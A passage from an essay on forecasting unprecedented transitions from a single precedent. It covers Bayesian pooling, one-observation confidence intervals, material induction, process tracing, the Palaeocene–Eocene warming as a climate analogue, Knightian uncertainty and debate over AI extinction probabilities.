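With a spread of 0.5, the weight on the precedent is 0.8 and the forecast centres on 1.6, a speed-up of about 40-fold. The variance is 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45, so the standard deviation is 0.67. With a spread of 2, the weight is 0.2 and the forecast centres on 0.4, a speed-up of about 2.5-fold. The variance is 0.8 + 4 = 4.8, so the standard deviation is 2.19.

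| | Between-case spread 0.5 | Between-case spread 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast before the precedent | No change | No change |
| Median forecast after it | 40-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Standard deviation before the precedent | 1.12 | 2.24 |
| Standard deviation after it | 0.67 | 2.19 |
| Chance that the next transition is a slowdown | 1% | 43% |
| Chance of a speed-up of at least 100-fold | 28% | 23% |
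| Chance of a speed-up of at least 1,000-fold | 2% | 12% |

The two forecasters saw the same event and started with the same beliefs about the average, but their medians differ by a factor of 16. The forecaster who assumes the larger spread learned very little from the event, since the standard deviation of that person's forecast hardly fell.

This second forecaster has the lower median, but the two nearly agree about the chance of another 100-fold speed-up, and the second gives a 1,000-fold speed-up about six times the probability that the first does. The second forecaster is therefore not the more conservative one. If we think that transitions vary a great deal, we should worry more about an extreme one, even though we expect less from a typical one.

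### Why one case cannot reveal the spread

At first, the precedent also seems to give a little evidence about which spread is right. Under the forecaster's prior, a result near 2 was fairly surprising if τ is 0.5 and less so if τ is 2. The likelihood ratio is about 1.7 in favour of the larger spread, so a forecaster who began by giving the two spreads equal odds would now give the larger one 62 percent.

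But this small preference comes from the prior for the average. If the forecaster had expected a typical speed-up of 100-fold instead of none, the precedent would be exactly at the centre of the prior, and the likelihood ratio would be 2 to 1 in favour of the smaller spread. One result can be far from our guess because cases vary widely or because our guess about the average was wrong, and we can't tell which from that result alone.

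A second case would give better evidence of how much transitions vary, because the gap between two transitions depends on that variation and not on their average. If the second speed-up were 10,000-fold, the gap alone would favour the larger spread by about 11 to 1, whatever the forecaster had believed about the average.

A single case cannot supply the spread, so it has to come from other information or assumptions. *Sigma One* (Madore, 2010) shows that an astronomer can calculate a spread from one observation, but only by adding constraints, such as that the quantity cannot be negative or exceed some maximum. A forecaster who cannot choose between a spread of 0.5 and one of 2 can average over both. If the forecaster starts with equal odds on each, the combined median in the example is about 15-fold. This figure reasonably summarizes the forecaster's uncertainty, but the precedent has done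 almost nothing to resolve that uncertainty.

### Confidence intervals from a single observation

Frequentist statisticians avoid priors and aim instead for procedures with guaranteed success rates. A 90 percent confidence interval for an average, for example, comes from a method that captures the true average at least 90 percent of the time over many repetitions, whatever the true average is. The textbook method estimates the spread from the sample, so with one observation it gives an interval containing every number.

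Surprisingly, other recipes do work with one. Rodríguez, in *Confidence Intervals From One Observation*, credits the engineer Robert Machol with discovering this in the 1960s. Before seeing the observation, x, we choose any number, a, as a guess. If x comes from a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation are both unknown, the interval

x ± 5|x − a|

contains the mean at least 90 percent of the time.

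The recipe works because its interval misses the mean only when x is more than five times as far from the mean as from the guess, a. If the guess is d standard deviations from the mean, x must land between 5d/6 and 5d/4 standard deviations from the mean on the same side. This strip is very narrow when the guess is good, so x seldom lands in it, and a terrible guess makes it wide but puts it so far out in the tail that x almost never reaches it. The interval misses most often when the guess is about one standard deviation from the mean, and even then it misses only 9.7 percent of the time.

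The statistician Herbert Robbins extended the result to any symmetric distribution with a single peak, but the interval must be wider, x ± 9|x − a|. The dangerous strip now runs from 9d/10 to 9d/8, which is the last fifth of the distance from the peak to the strip's far edge. Since the distribution never rises away from the peak, the strip holds at most a fifth of the probability over that distance. By symmetry, no more than half of all the probability is on that side of the peak, so the strip holds at most 10 percent of the total.

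Rodríguez turns this into a bet. Each round, you choose any such distribution and show him one number drawn from it. He wins $1 if his interval contains the centre and pays you $5 if it doesn't. Whatever distributions you choose, he expects to make at least 40 cents a round.

David Edelman dropped the symmetry requirement in 1990. Without it, all the probability could be on the dangerous side, so the multiplier has to rise to about 20. The interval also locates the distribution's peak instead of its mean. Paul and Kuchibhotla (2025), in *Finite sample valid confidence sets of mode*, call this one of the most remarkable results of its kind, but Portnoy and DasGupta (2022), in *Valid confidence intervals for μ,σ when there is only one observation available*, describe the results for a single quantity as "mainly an intriguing curiosity".

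These intervals are so wide that a forecaster could hardly disagree with them. If we apply Machol's recipe to the 100-fold precedent and guess that there is no speed-up, we get 2 ± 10 on the log scale, which puts the typical transition somewhere between a hundred-million-fold slowdown and a trillion-fold speed-up. The recipe uses only the distance between x and the guess a, so it must multiply that distance by enough to allow for the times when x falls near a by luck. Raising the confidence level also widens the interval unusually fast. With one observation and an unknown standard deviation, moving from 95 to 99 percent confidence makes the interval about five times as wide, compared with about a third wider when the standard deviation is known.

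These intervals are also for the mean rather than the next case, which will differ from the mean by an unknown amount. If our guess happens to equal the true mean, Machol's interval is certain to contain the mean, but it misses the next case about 13 percent of the time.

We still know nearly as little about the spread between cases as before. An observation has only about a 10 percent chance of landing within an eighth of a standard deviation of any fixed number, so we can say with 90 percent confidence that the standard deviation is less than 8|x − a|. In our example that limit is 16 on the log scale, which allows cases to typically differ by a factor of ten quadrillion. Rodríguez could get a lower limit above zero for the standard deviation only by assuming that the mean is within some number of standard deviations of the guess. This is reasonable for his own example of measuring a desk,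 because he knows roughly how long desks are and how finely a ruler is marked, but someone forecasting an unprecedented transition has no comparable knowledge.

### How prior belief gets back in

The guarantee holds for any guess, but the intervals are shortest on average when the guess equals the mean, so the sensible choice is our best prior estimate of the mean. For example, guessing a speed-up of about 32-fold (1.5 on the log scale) instead of none shrinks Machol's interval for the same precedent to 2 ± 2.5. Rodríguez remarks that choosing the guess this way looks like Bayesianism "sneaking in".

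*Anytime-valid t-tests and confidence sequences for Gaussian means with unknown variance* (2023) points out that one-observation intervals of this type contain the guess, a, whatever we observe. Someone who guesses "no speed-up" can therefore never rule it out with such an interval, even if the precedent was a billion-fold speed-up.

The statistician Charles Stein presented the puzzle to a Stanford class in 1965 as "an amusing problem". Portnoy (2019), in *Invariance, Optimality, and a 1-Observation Confidence Interval for a Normal Mean*, found the interval with the smallest maximum expected length for a given success rate. Gerard (2026), in *Constructing and extending n=1 Bayesian confidence intervals for location parameters*, showed that one such interval, centred halfway between the observation x and the guess a, is what we would get by treating the guess as a second observation and applying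 the textbook method to the pair.

Gerard also derived almost the same interval from Bayes' rule. His prior has no built-in scale and assumes that the mean is exactly one standard deviation from the guess. Nobody would believe this assumption, but a single observation can't contradict it, because under a prior with no built-in scale, one observation doesn't change our beliefs about the ratio of the guess's error to the spread. With two or more observations, the data can contradict the assumption, and Gerard found that the Bayesian intervals lose their guaranteed success rate.

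Gerard then applied the method to a real case with one precedent. In October 2017 astronomers discovered 'Oumuamua, the first known object to pass through the Solar System from outside it. Far from the Sun, its speed relative to the Sun was 26.4 kilometres per second. Eight months earlier, another team had predicted that such objects would average about 25. Using that prediction as the guess, he calculated a 95 percent interval of 12.2 to 39.2 for the average speed.

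The second such object, found in 2019, had a speed of 32.3. The third, found in 2025, had a speed of 58.0. In Gerard's forecast based on 'Oumuamua alone, a speed at least that extreme had a probability of about 2.5 percent. He suggests that the third object may come from a different population of stars, or that the speeds do not follow a normal distribution. With all three objects, his interval for the average is 6.6 to 64.3, more than twice as wide as with one. The first object had matched the prediction closely, which made the spread look small. Someone who sees a single transition that fits their expectations could easily underestimate the spread in the same way.

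### Whether the prior does all the work

A sceptic could object that the Bayesian forecast is only the forecaster's opinion in mathematical form. We cannot estimate the spread from one precedent, and the spread largely determines the forecast, so we could get nearly any forecast by choosing the right prior.

We can test this by varying the prior in the two-level model while keeping the precedent fixed at 100-fold:

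| Prior for the average | Median forecast, spread 0.5 | Median forecast, spread 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on no speed-up, standard deviation 1 | 40-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Centred on a 10-fold speed-up, standard deviation 1 | 63-fold | 16-fold |
| Centred on no speed-up, standard deviation 3 | 88-fold | 24-fold |

If transitions are much alike, the precedent largely determines the forecast, and the three priors lead to forecasts within a factor of about 2 of one another. If transitions vary widely, the forecasts differ by a factor of about 10. The objection is therefore roughly right if transitions vary widely and much weaker if they are alike, but we cannot infer from the precedent how much they vary.

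Bayesians can reply that the model at least lets people see which assumption they disagree about. Gelman makes a similar point about models with several groups, where the statistical question of how far to pool the groups becomes a factual question about how much they differ. If one person says a single precedent is worthless and another says it is the best evidence we have, they may only be assuming different values of τ, rather than disagreeing about the nature of evidence. They can then look for evidence about τ, for instance by checking how much other kinds of transition have varied, which is a more modest use of reference classes than taking the forecast itself from them.

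The reply works only if both people accept the rest of the model. Someone may think that the next transition is of a different kind and that the precedent should therefore count for less. Partial exchangeability allows for this by giving each kind of transition its own average. If the forecaster's beliefs about the two averages have a correlation of 0.5, the 40-fold forecast falls to about 6-fold. But the correlation is another number that the forecaster cannot estimate from the precedent. A single case is also a poor test of the model, because almost any version will fit it. With many cases, the forecaster could discover that the model was wrong, perhaps because the results showed a trend, and replace it.

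For this reason I find the reply convincing as a way to organise a disagreement, but not as a way to settle it.

To justify a small spread, a forecaster needs to find out what determined the size of the precedent and have a reason to think the same cause will operate with similar strength next time.

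## The mechanistic view: explain the precedent, then ask whether its cause recurs

In *A System of Logic* (1843), Mill noticed that people sometimes treat a single case as conclusive. When a chemist announces the properties of a newly discovered substance, other chemists expect every sample to have them. If they repeat the experiment, it is because they doubt that the chemist did it properly, not because they think one result is too few. But Mill thought people should believe a reliable witness who reported catching a grey crow in some little-explored region, however many black crows they had seen. He wrote that whoever could explain why one instance is sometimes enough, when thousands sometimes count for little, "has solved the problem of induction".

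Mill wrote that whatever is true in one case is true in all cases of a certain description, and "the only difficulty is, to find what description". On this view, what happened in industrialising Britain would happen again in any society that resembled Britain in the right respects. Someone who knew those respects could forecast from Britain alone.

### Bismuth and wax

The philosopher of science John Norton (2003) compares two arguments in *A Material Theory of Induction*. The first is that some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all bismuth does. The second is that some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all wax does. The two have the same form, but chemistry textbooks routinely rely on arguments like the first, while the second is very weak. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally share their physical properties. "Wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, so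 there is no reason to expect all wax to melt at the same temperature.

Norton concludes that no rule about the form of an argument can separate the good inference from the bad one. Adding a condition, such as that the samples must come from a uniform class, doesn't help, because without mentioning facts about bismuth and wax, we can only define a uniform class as one for which this kind of argument works. Norton therefore holds that every inductive inference depends on facts about its own subject, which he sums up as "All induction is local". These facts can have exceptions. Sulphur comes in several forms with different melting points, so a chemist who generalized from only one of them would be wrong about the others.

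The bismuth example also shows how a forecaster can solve the problem with the two-level model. The between-case spread can't be estimated from a single case, but it can be estimated from knowledge of chemistry. Samples of an element hardly differ in their melting points, so the first sample should get almost all the weight. Waxes vary widely, so the first sample should get much less. Knowing the cause of a result can therefore replace a count of cases. Armstrong similarly used the explanation of Goodhart's law to say where the law would not apply.

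This reasoning still relies on counting cases, but the cases are elements rather than samples of bismuth. Chemists are confident that elements are uniform because they have tested many samples of many elements, and Norton takes "most likely" here to mean how often such conclusions have held. A forecaster who wants to do the same for a unique transition has to break it into parts that have happened many times. Economists have only one industrial revolution to study, but they have observed many firms deciding whether to replace workers with machines.

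Counting cases works without an explanation if there are enough of them. Norton (2002) points out in *A Survey of Inductive Generalization* that people knew salting preserves food long before they knew about the microbes it kills. Someone with only one precedent can't rely on counting, so more depends on getting the explanation right.

### Finding the cause inside a single case

A historian cannot rerun the precedent the way a chemist can melt a sample of bismuth again, but a single case may contain a lot of evidence about its own cause. Political scientists use "process tracing" to explain a single event by comparing rival explanations with what people said, did and wrote at the time.

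Two of the standard tests are the hoop test and the smoking gun test, which Mahoney credits to the political scientist Stephen Van Evera. An explanation must pass a hoop test to stay in contention. For example, a murder suspect who was in another country that night did not do it, but being in town proves very little. Passing a smoking gun test is strong evidence for an explanation, as when a suspect is found holding the gun, but failing it hardly matters because most murderers are never found that way.

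Likelihood ratios quantify the difference. If a guilty suspect had a 99 percent chance of being in town and an innocent one had a 50 percent chance, being in town about doubles the odds of guilt, and being away divides them by 50. If the police had a 20 percent chance of finding a guilty suspect with the gun and a 0.1 percent chance of finding an innocent one with it, finding the gun multiplies the odds by 200, and not finding it lowers them by about a fifth.

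Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, think researchers should drop the named tests and use these ratios instead, because evidence differs in strength and not in type. They express a ratio in decibels, as ten times its base-10 logarithm, and suggest treating about 30 decibels, or 1,000 to 1, as decisive. The political scientist Andrew Bennett had earlier illustrated a smoking gun with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05. That is a ratio of 4, or 6 decibels, which Fairfield and Charman consider much too weak to count as a smoking gun.

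They also insist on naming the rival explanations. Suppose the police find suspect A's glove at the scene. The glove is weak evidence against A if the only other suspect is A's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it, but much stronger evidence if the only other suspect is a stranger. We can't say how likely the police would be to find the glove if A were innocent until we say who else might have done it. For the same reason, we can't test a proposed cause of the industrial revolution against the bare claim that something else caused it.

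Their worked example is a 2005 tax reform in Chile, in which the right-wing opposition voted to abolish a tax break that benefited the richest 0.5 percent, after years of defending it. Fairfield argues that the opposition did this because President Ricardo Lagos publicly challenged it to, in the middle of an election campaign in which inequality had become a major issue, and it was afraid of losing votes. The rival explanations are that Chile's stable party system encourages cooperation, that parties always move towards what the median voter wants, and that the tax break had become less valuable to the right's wealthy supporters. A right-wing deputy told Fairfield that the coalition had reluctantly accepted the reform to protect its presidential candidate, which would be an odd thing to say if any of the rival explanations were enough to explain the vote.

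Fairfield and Charman imagine a very sceptical reader who starts at 50 decibels against the explanation relative to each rival, or odds of 1 to 100,000. One piece of evidence worth 30 decibels would bring the odds to 1 to 100, and two would bring them to 10 to 1 in favour. But the second piece must still be worth 30 decibels once the first is known. If two politicians repeated the same newspaper story, the second statement would add much less.

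Two of the six pieces of evidence come from before 2005. Centre-left politicians considered the reform several times in the 1990s but dropped it because the right resisted, and early in Lagos's term his government failed to reach an agreement with business. There was no such public challenge on those occasions, and the reform did not happen. So even this single-case study relied on comparisons with other times. Someone studying a unique transition can also look at the years before it and the places where it might have happened but didn't, which helps with the missing denominator too.

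Fairfield and Charman admit that putting numbers on such evidence is somewhat arbitrary, but they regard probability as the right logic for all uncertain reasoning. Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), disagrees. He thinks probabilities are appropriate only where facts about the subject justify them, and that anyone who uses them must show this case by case. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, defends the numbers by citing a colleague's remark that they only make visible the judgements researchers already make. Both sides would look for the same evidence when choosing between explanations, so the disagreement matters mainly if a forecaster wants a final probability.

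Even if Fairfield is right about Chile, a similar appeal would not necessarily work in Peru. The evidence is about why one parliament voted as it did, so we need an analogy to apply the lesson elsewhere.

### What makes an analogy sound

The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed setting out an analogy as a table, with the familiar case in one column and the new case in the other. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* explains that she distinguished "horizontal" relations, which connect the two columns, from "vertical" ones, which connect properties within a column. Suppose a drug lowers cholesterol in mice by blocking an enzyme in the liver. The resemblance between a mouse's liver and a person's is a horizontal relation, and the connection between blocking the enzyme and lowering cholesterol is a vertical one.

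Hesse thought that the vertical relations in a good scientific analogy should be causal, and that the known differences between the cases must not involve anything essential to the cause. It doesn't matter that mice have fur, but it would matter a great deal if people had a second enzyme that did the same job. So adding up similarities is a poor way to judge an analogy, because one difference in something essential to the cause can outweigh many similarities.

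The philosopher Paul Bartha thinks that Hesse relied too much on horizontal resemblance and on vague ideas of what makes an analogy good. He asks for an explicit account of how the known features of the familiar case produce the result, so that we can check piece by piece whether the same connection could hold in the new case. Bartha (2020) nonetheless agrees with Norton that no formal scheme fits all analogies. Norton also argues that scientists treat an analogy as a fact about the world, not as a form of argument. On his view, if mice and people have the same enzyme, that fact supports a prediction from mice to people, and calling it an analogy adds no further support.

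The two philosophers give forecasters much the same advice, which is to write down the steps that led to the precedent and check each one in the new case. The AI researcher Quintin Pope does this when he argues that the sudden rise of human culture had a cause that AI training lacks.

### A climate precedent

The Palaeocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum, about 56 million years ago, is a well-studied precedent for a rapid release of carbon. Thousands of petagrams of carbon (a petagram is a billion tonnes) entered the air and the oceans. *Enhanced marine burial of terrestrial organic carbon through the Palaeocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum* (Inglis, Hemingway and colleagues, 2026) reports that carbon dioxide in the air rose from about 1,200 to 2,500 parts per million, and that the world warmed by 4 to 6°C over some 10,000 years.

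These figures constrain estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Each doubling of the concentration traps roughly the same amount of extra heat, so warming depends more on the ratio of the two concentrations than on the difference. An increase from 1,200 to 2,500 is slightly more than one doubling, which suggests about 4 to 6°C of warming per doubling.

The starting CO2 concentration is uncertain, but the estimated warming per doubling depends little on it. Rogger, Korasidis and colleagues (2025), in *Loss of vegetation functions during the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum*, used climate simulations ranging from 680 to 1,590 parts per million of CO2 and put the warming at 5 to 6°C. That increase in CO2 is about 1.2 doublings, which gives between 4 and 5°C of warming per doubling.

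Physicists have shown in the laboratory that carbon dioxide traps heat, so we don't need a second event of this kind to know it. The event adds a measurement of how the whole planet responded once oceans, clouds and plants had all reacted.

The speed of the release is harder to estimate, because geologists can't date the sediments finely enough. Zeebe, Ridgwell and Zachos (2016), in *Anthropogenic carbon release rate unprecedented during the past 66 million years*, instead compared two records in a sediment core from New Jersey. Carbon isotopes record when the carbon arrived, and oxygen isotopes record when the water warmed. The oceans take time to heat up, so warming should lag noticeably behind a fast release, but the core shows no clear lag. In their model, if 3,000 petagrams were released over 2,000 years, warming would lag by about 135 years, and a lag of more than 38 years would have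 been detectable in the core. Only a release lasting at least 4,000 years fits. They divided an estimated 2,500 to 4,500 petagrams by 4,000 years and got a maximum sustained rate of 0.6 to 1.1 petagrams a year.

Set out in Hesse's columns, the comparison with today looks like this, with the top of the ancient rate raised to 1.7 to reflect later estimates:

| | Palaeocene–Eocene event | Today |
|---|---|---|
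| Peak rate of carbon release, petagrams a year | 0.6 to 1.7 | About 11 |
| Length of the main release | At least 4,000 years | About 250 years so far |
| Carbon dioxide beforehand, parts per million | About 700 to 1,200 | 280 |
| Polar ice | Little or none | Two large ice sheets |
| Source of the carbon | Volcanoes, probably with methane and other organic carbon | Mostly fossil fuels |

Each difference affects only some forecasts. The estimate of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide is still fairly reliable, although ice complicates it. Melting ice causes further warming because ice reflects sunlight, and the ancient world had hardly any ice to melt. We also can't use the event to estimate how quickly Greenland and Antarctica will lose their ice.

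How fast carbon is released matters most for living things. The deep ocean and its sediments can neutralise much of the acid that carbon forms, but they need time, so surface water takes the full effect of a fast release. Zeebe and colleagues therefore expect future extinctions to exceed the fairly limited ones of the ancient event, but we can't estimate from that event by how much.

The findings about plants support a similar argument. Rogger and colleagues simulated vegetation that migrated and evolved at various speeds and compared the results with fossil pollen and spores. At the two mid-latitude sites, the simulations in which plants adapted slowly matched the fossils best. In these simulations, plants became less productive across much of the world, and the carbon stored in vegetation and soils stayed low for up to 70,000 to 100,000 years. If plants could not keep up with warming spread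 over millennia, they will probably not keep up with similar warming in a few centuries, which would give them even less time to migrate and evolve. However, the simulations advance in steps of 10,000 years, so they cannot show how soon the damage would begin.

Researchers have also looked for precedents closer to today's rate of carbon release. *Massive release of predominantly magmatic carbon drove an Early Jurassic hyperthermal* (2026) compares peak rates across several events. The Early Jurassic release peaked at 0.16 petagrams a year. The end-Permian release, which accompanied the worst known mass extinction, peaked at about 5 petagrams a year, less than half of today's rate. Faster releases tended to accompany worse losses, as the argument about speed predicts. This reference class is small, but its members share a cause as well as a description. However, the ancient rates are averages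 over long periods and could hide short bursts. Zeebe and colleagues could not rule out pulses shorter than about 40 years.

A smaller release came shortly before the main Palaeocene–Eocene event. *Millennial-timescale thermogenic CO2 release preceding the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum* (2025) attributes it largely to carbon dioxide released when magma heated rocks. *A modern-like rate of climate change observed in the latest Paleocene* (Li, Jiang and Wu, 2026), a conference abstract, estimates that this episode lasted 6,000 to 8,000 years and lowered the surface ocean's pH by 0.1 to 0.3, at a rate of the same order as today's. But surface-ocean pH has fallen by about 0.1 since the industrial revolution, so the rates can match only if the ancient drop happened within a small part of those millennia. If it did, this smaller event is a better precedent than the main one for the speed of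 change, though a worse one for its size.

Climate scientists therefore use the Palaeocene–Eocene event for conclusions that depend on causes it shares with the present, rather than asking whether it is a good precedent in general. They use other evidence for the remaining conclusions.

### Several explanations for one event

The same event also shows how hard it can be to identify a cause. Its main geochemical trace is a drop of about 4 parts per thousand in the share of carbon-13, a heavy form of carbon. Seabed methane contains very little carbon-13, so a small amount would produce the drop. Volcanic carbon contains more, so it would take a much larger amount to have the same effect.

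Suppose that the oceans and air held 40,000 petagrams of carbon to begin with, and that the new carbon had s parts per thousand less carbon-13 than they did. The amount needed is then:

40,000 × 4 / (s − 4)

For methane, s is about 60 and the answer is about 2,900 petagrams. For a mostly volcanic mixture with an s of 15, the answer is about 14,500 petagrams. The carbon-13 record fits both amounts equally well.

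If warming released methane from the seabed during the Palaeocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum, today's warming might do the same, and the world could heat up much more than our own emissions would suggest. If the carbon came from volcanoes, the event gives little reason to expect this. Gutjahr, Ridgwell and colleagues (2017) added evidence about how acidic the ocean became in *Very large release of mostly volcanic carbon during the Palaeocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum*. They concluded that the release exceeded 10,000 petagrams, came mainly from volcanoes in the North Atlantic, and owed little to feedbacks from warming. Rogger and colleagues (2025) still described the source as probably a mixture of volcanic, organic and methane carbon.

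Supporters of the mechanistic view can reply that rival explanations usually have different implications that a second kind of evidence can test, as the record of acidity partly did. Some forecasts also don't depend on which explanation is right. We can estimate the warming per doubling of carbon dioxide from carbon dioxide levels and temperatures without knowing where the carbon came from. But climate scientists can collect more sediment from the ocean floor. For precedents that left fewer traces, two explanations may fit all the surviving evidence and still imply opposite forecasts.

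### Thinking we understand

People are also poor judges of how well they understand causes. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in a 2002 paper. They asked people to rate their understanding of devices such as zips and flush toilets, write out step by step how the devices work, and then rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. People were much better at judging their knowledge of facts, such as capital cities, and of film plots. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people mistake being able to see or name a device's parts for knowing how the parts work together.

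A forecaster who can tell the story of the industrial revolution may mistake that for knowing its cause, and the mistake could change a forecast a great deal. Suppose the proposed cause is present in a new case, and a transition has a 90 percent chance of following if the explanation is right and a 20 percent chance if it is wrong. A forecaster who is 80 percent sure of the explanation should give the transition a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 76 percent, while one who is only 40 percent sure should give it 48 percent.

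The experiment suggests a remedy, since trying to write out an explanation was enough to lower people's ratings. Norton's requirement to state the facts behind an inference, and Fairfield and Charman's requirement to name the rivals, force a forecaster to do something similar. Still, the participants were rating their knowledge of household devices. Historians who have spent decades on one event may be better calibrated, or they may have become attached to a theory, and the experiment doesn't show which.

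### What the model leaves out

A model can be right about everything it includes and still give the wrong answer because it leaves something out. Widely used models of the ancient warming leave out the burial of plant and soil carbon that rivers wash into the sea, although this process removes carbon from the air. Inglis and colleagues examined sediments from five coastal sites and found that plant and soil carbon made up about 40 to 95 percent of the organic carbon there, compared with 12 to 20 percent in modern marine sediments. At some sites, rivers carried so much more of it into the sea during the warming that its burial rose 10-fold or even 50-fold.

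Including the missing process would make the climate recover faster in those models. But other evidence suggests that the real recovery was slower than modellers thought. Owen (2025) reports in the magazine *Eos* on a study that estimated it took more than 145,000 years, and says that the effects of today's emissions may also last longer than most carbon cycle models predict. Adding the missing process would tend to widen the gap between the models and this evidence, which suggests that the models also lack something else, possibly the slow recovery of vegetation that Rogger and colleagues describe.

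None of this would offset much of today's emissions. At the upper estimate, rivers and coasts buried 81 million tonnes of land carbon a year during the ancient event, less than 1 percent of what people now release.

Researchers found these omissions by comparing their models with the precedent. Although a single event can't supply a base rate, modellers can check whether a model reproduces a well-recorded one, and correct the model if it doesn't before applying it to the future. This works only for processes that mattered in the precedent. A model could leave out a process that becomes important only when carbon arrives ten times as fast, or only on a planet with ice sheets, and still reproduce the ancient warming. Zeebe and colleagues call the present a "no-analogue" state for this reason, and warn that the climate may respond in unforeseeable ways.

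## The view that one case supports no usable probability

A forecaster who suspects that a model omits something important can decline to give a probability. People who recommend this say we can't use the precedent to estimate how probable another transition is, and that an invented number misleads people more than admitting ignorance would. They don't say the precedent is irrelevant. Some of them think nobody understands it well enough, as the AI researcher Jan Kulveit argues about the origin of human culture. The more general argument comes from economics.

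### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) distinguished three kinds of probability. We can calculate the first kind without any trials, as with the chance of rolling a six with a fair die. We find the second kind by counting similar cases, as with the chance that a house will burn down. The third kind is an estimate, for which there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer does some calculations, forms an opinion and probably has a feeling about how likely it is to be right. But there are too few similar decisions to test that feeling against, so Knight thought it misleading to treat it as an objective probability.

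The distinction matters in business because a firm can treat a measurable risk as an ordinary cost. A champagne maker knows roughly what share of its bottles will burst and includes the loss in the price. Nobody can do this for a one-off decision. Economists now call unmeasurable risk Knightian uncertainty.

Like Tetlock, Knight accepted that uniqueness is a matter of degree, so no sharp line separates estimates from probabilities based on counting. He also pointed out that we can judge an estimate by the past record of the person making it, even without a record of similar situations. Modern forecasting tournaments rely on this idea.

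Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, used examples to explain what he meant by uncertainty. Roulette was not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy was only slightly uncertain, and the weather was moderately so. The prospect of a European war was uncertain, and so were the price of copper twenty years ahead and the date at which a new invention would become obsolete. About such things, he wrote, "We simply do not know." A transition with one precedent seems to belong in this last group.

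Keynes also wrote that instead of admitting this, people assume the present will continue, trust that market prices already reflect the future, and copy one another. These habits feel like knowledge, but they have so little basis that they can break down without warning.

In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the economist John Kay and the former Bank of England governor Mervyn King revived the distinction in new terms. They call uncertainty resolvable if we can look up the answer or describe the outcomes with a known probability distribution. All other uncertainty is radical, and they think it covers most decisions people face. Often we don't even know what kinds of thing might happen.

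This creates a problem for Bayesians, who have to divide their probability among a list of hypotheses. Someone in 1700 could not have given a probability to an industrial revolution without first thinking of one. A careful forecaster can reserve some probability for "something else", but it is hard to say how much. That probability is also hard to update, for the same reason that Fairfield and Charman insist on naming the rival explanations.

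Kay and King's favourite illustration is COVID-19. In *Radical Uncertainty*, they argue that people knew pandemics were likely but could not have attached a probability to a virus emerging from Wuhan in December 2019. The example is weaker than it looks, because a health ministry doesn't need to know the city and the month, and "likely" is already a rough probability. In *How to handle an uncertain future*, Kuper (2020) imagines an analyst before COVID-19 who notices that the West had not had a pandemic on the scale of the Spanish flu for a century, and concludes that the chance of one is negligible. The analyst's mistake is to misread this record, not to estimate a probability from it. One such pandemic in a century suggests a chance of about 10 percent per decade, which is plenty to justify preparing.

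Kay and King want decision-makers to ask "What is going on here?" before they ask for probabilities. Their example is Barack Obama's 2011 decision whether to raid the compound where the CIA thought Osama bin Laden was hiding. As Next Big Idea Club's *Radical Uncertainty* recounts, one adviser was 95 percent certain that bin Laden was there, others said 80 percent, and some went lower. UnHerd's review, *The madness of Mervyn King's uncertainty* (2020), agrees that forecasters should be humble about their models but argues that they can keep them, using wide error bars and leaving room for the unexpected.

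### The case against AI extinction probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) apply a similar argument to forecasts of existential risk from AI. They accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they object that governments might use these probabilities to justify burdensome restrictions, such as limits on releasing AI models openly. They argue that a government owes the people it restricts an explanation they could reasonably accept, and they consider three ways to provide one.

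Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters can't predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI, or lose control of it, by using reference classes such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or accidents that killed many people.

A tested theory could replace the reference class, as it partly does for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact must be to darken the sky long enough to destroy agriculture. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and how governments respond to it.

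That leaves personal judgment, and the judgments differ enormously. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on earlier questions, spent months trying to persuade one another. These were their estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
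|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor add that later forecasters may start from these published medians, so estimates could converge without new evidence. This would be a modern case of the copying Keynes described.

Forecasters with the best records may not be reliable here, because skill at predicting elections does not necessarily carry over to predicting extinction, and ordinary records hardly test how people handle rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The second could overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, showing reliably that the first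 is better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

These figures are so large partly because the forecasters answer different questions, which makes the comparison depend heavily on luck. If they answer the same questions, about 100,000 are enough under either rule, and about 1,000 if every event has a true probability below 1 percent. The flaw is therefore detectable in principle, but nobody has a record of forecasting a thousand rare events that resemble an unprecedented transition.

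Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, nevertheless call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They think how quickly people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the technology will. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central.

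They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which many forecasts of explosive progress assume. They have begun testing it by giving AI agents long, open-ended research tasks. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. A failure by today's agents is weak evidence about next year's, but the researchers can repeat the test with each new model. This lets them correct a forecast about AI research while the forecast is still useful, which is not possible for a forecast about extinction.

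### Deciding without a single number

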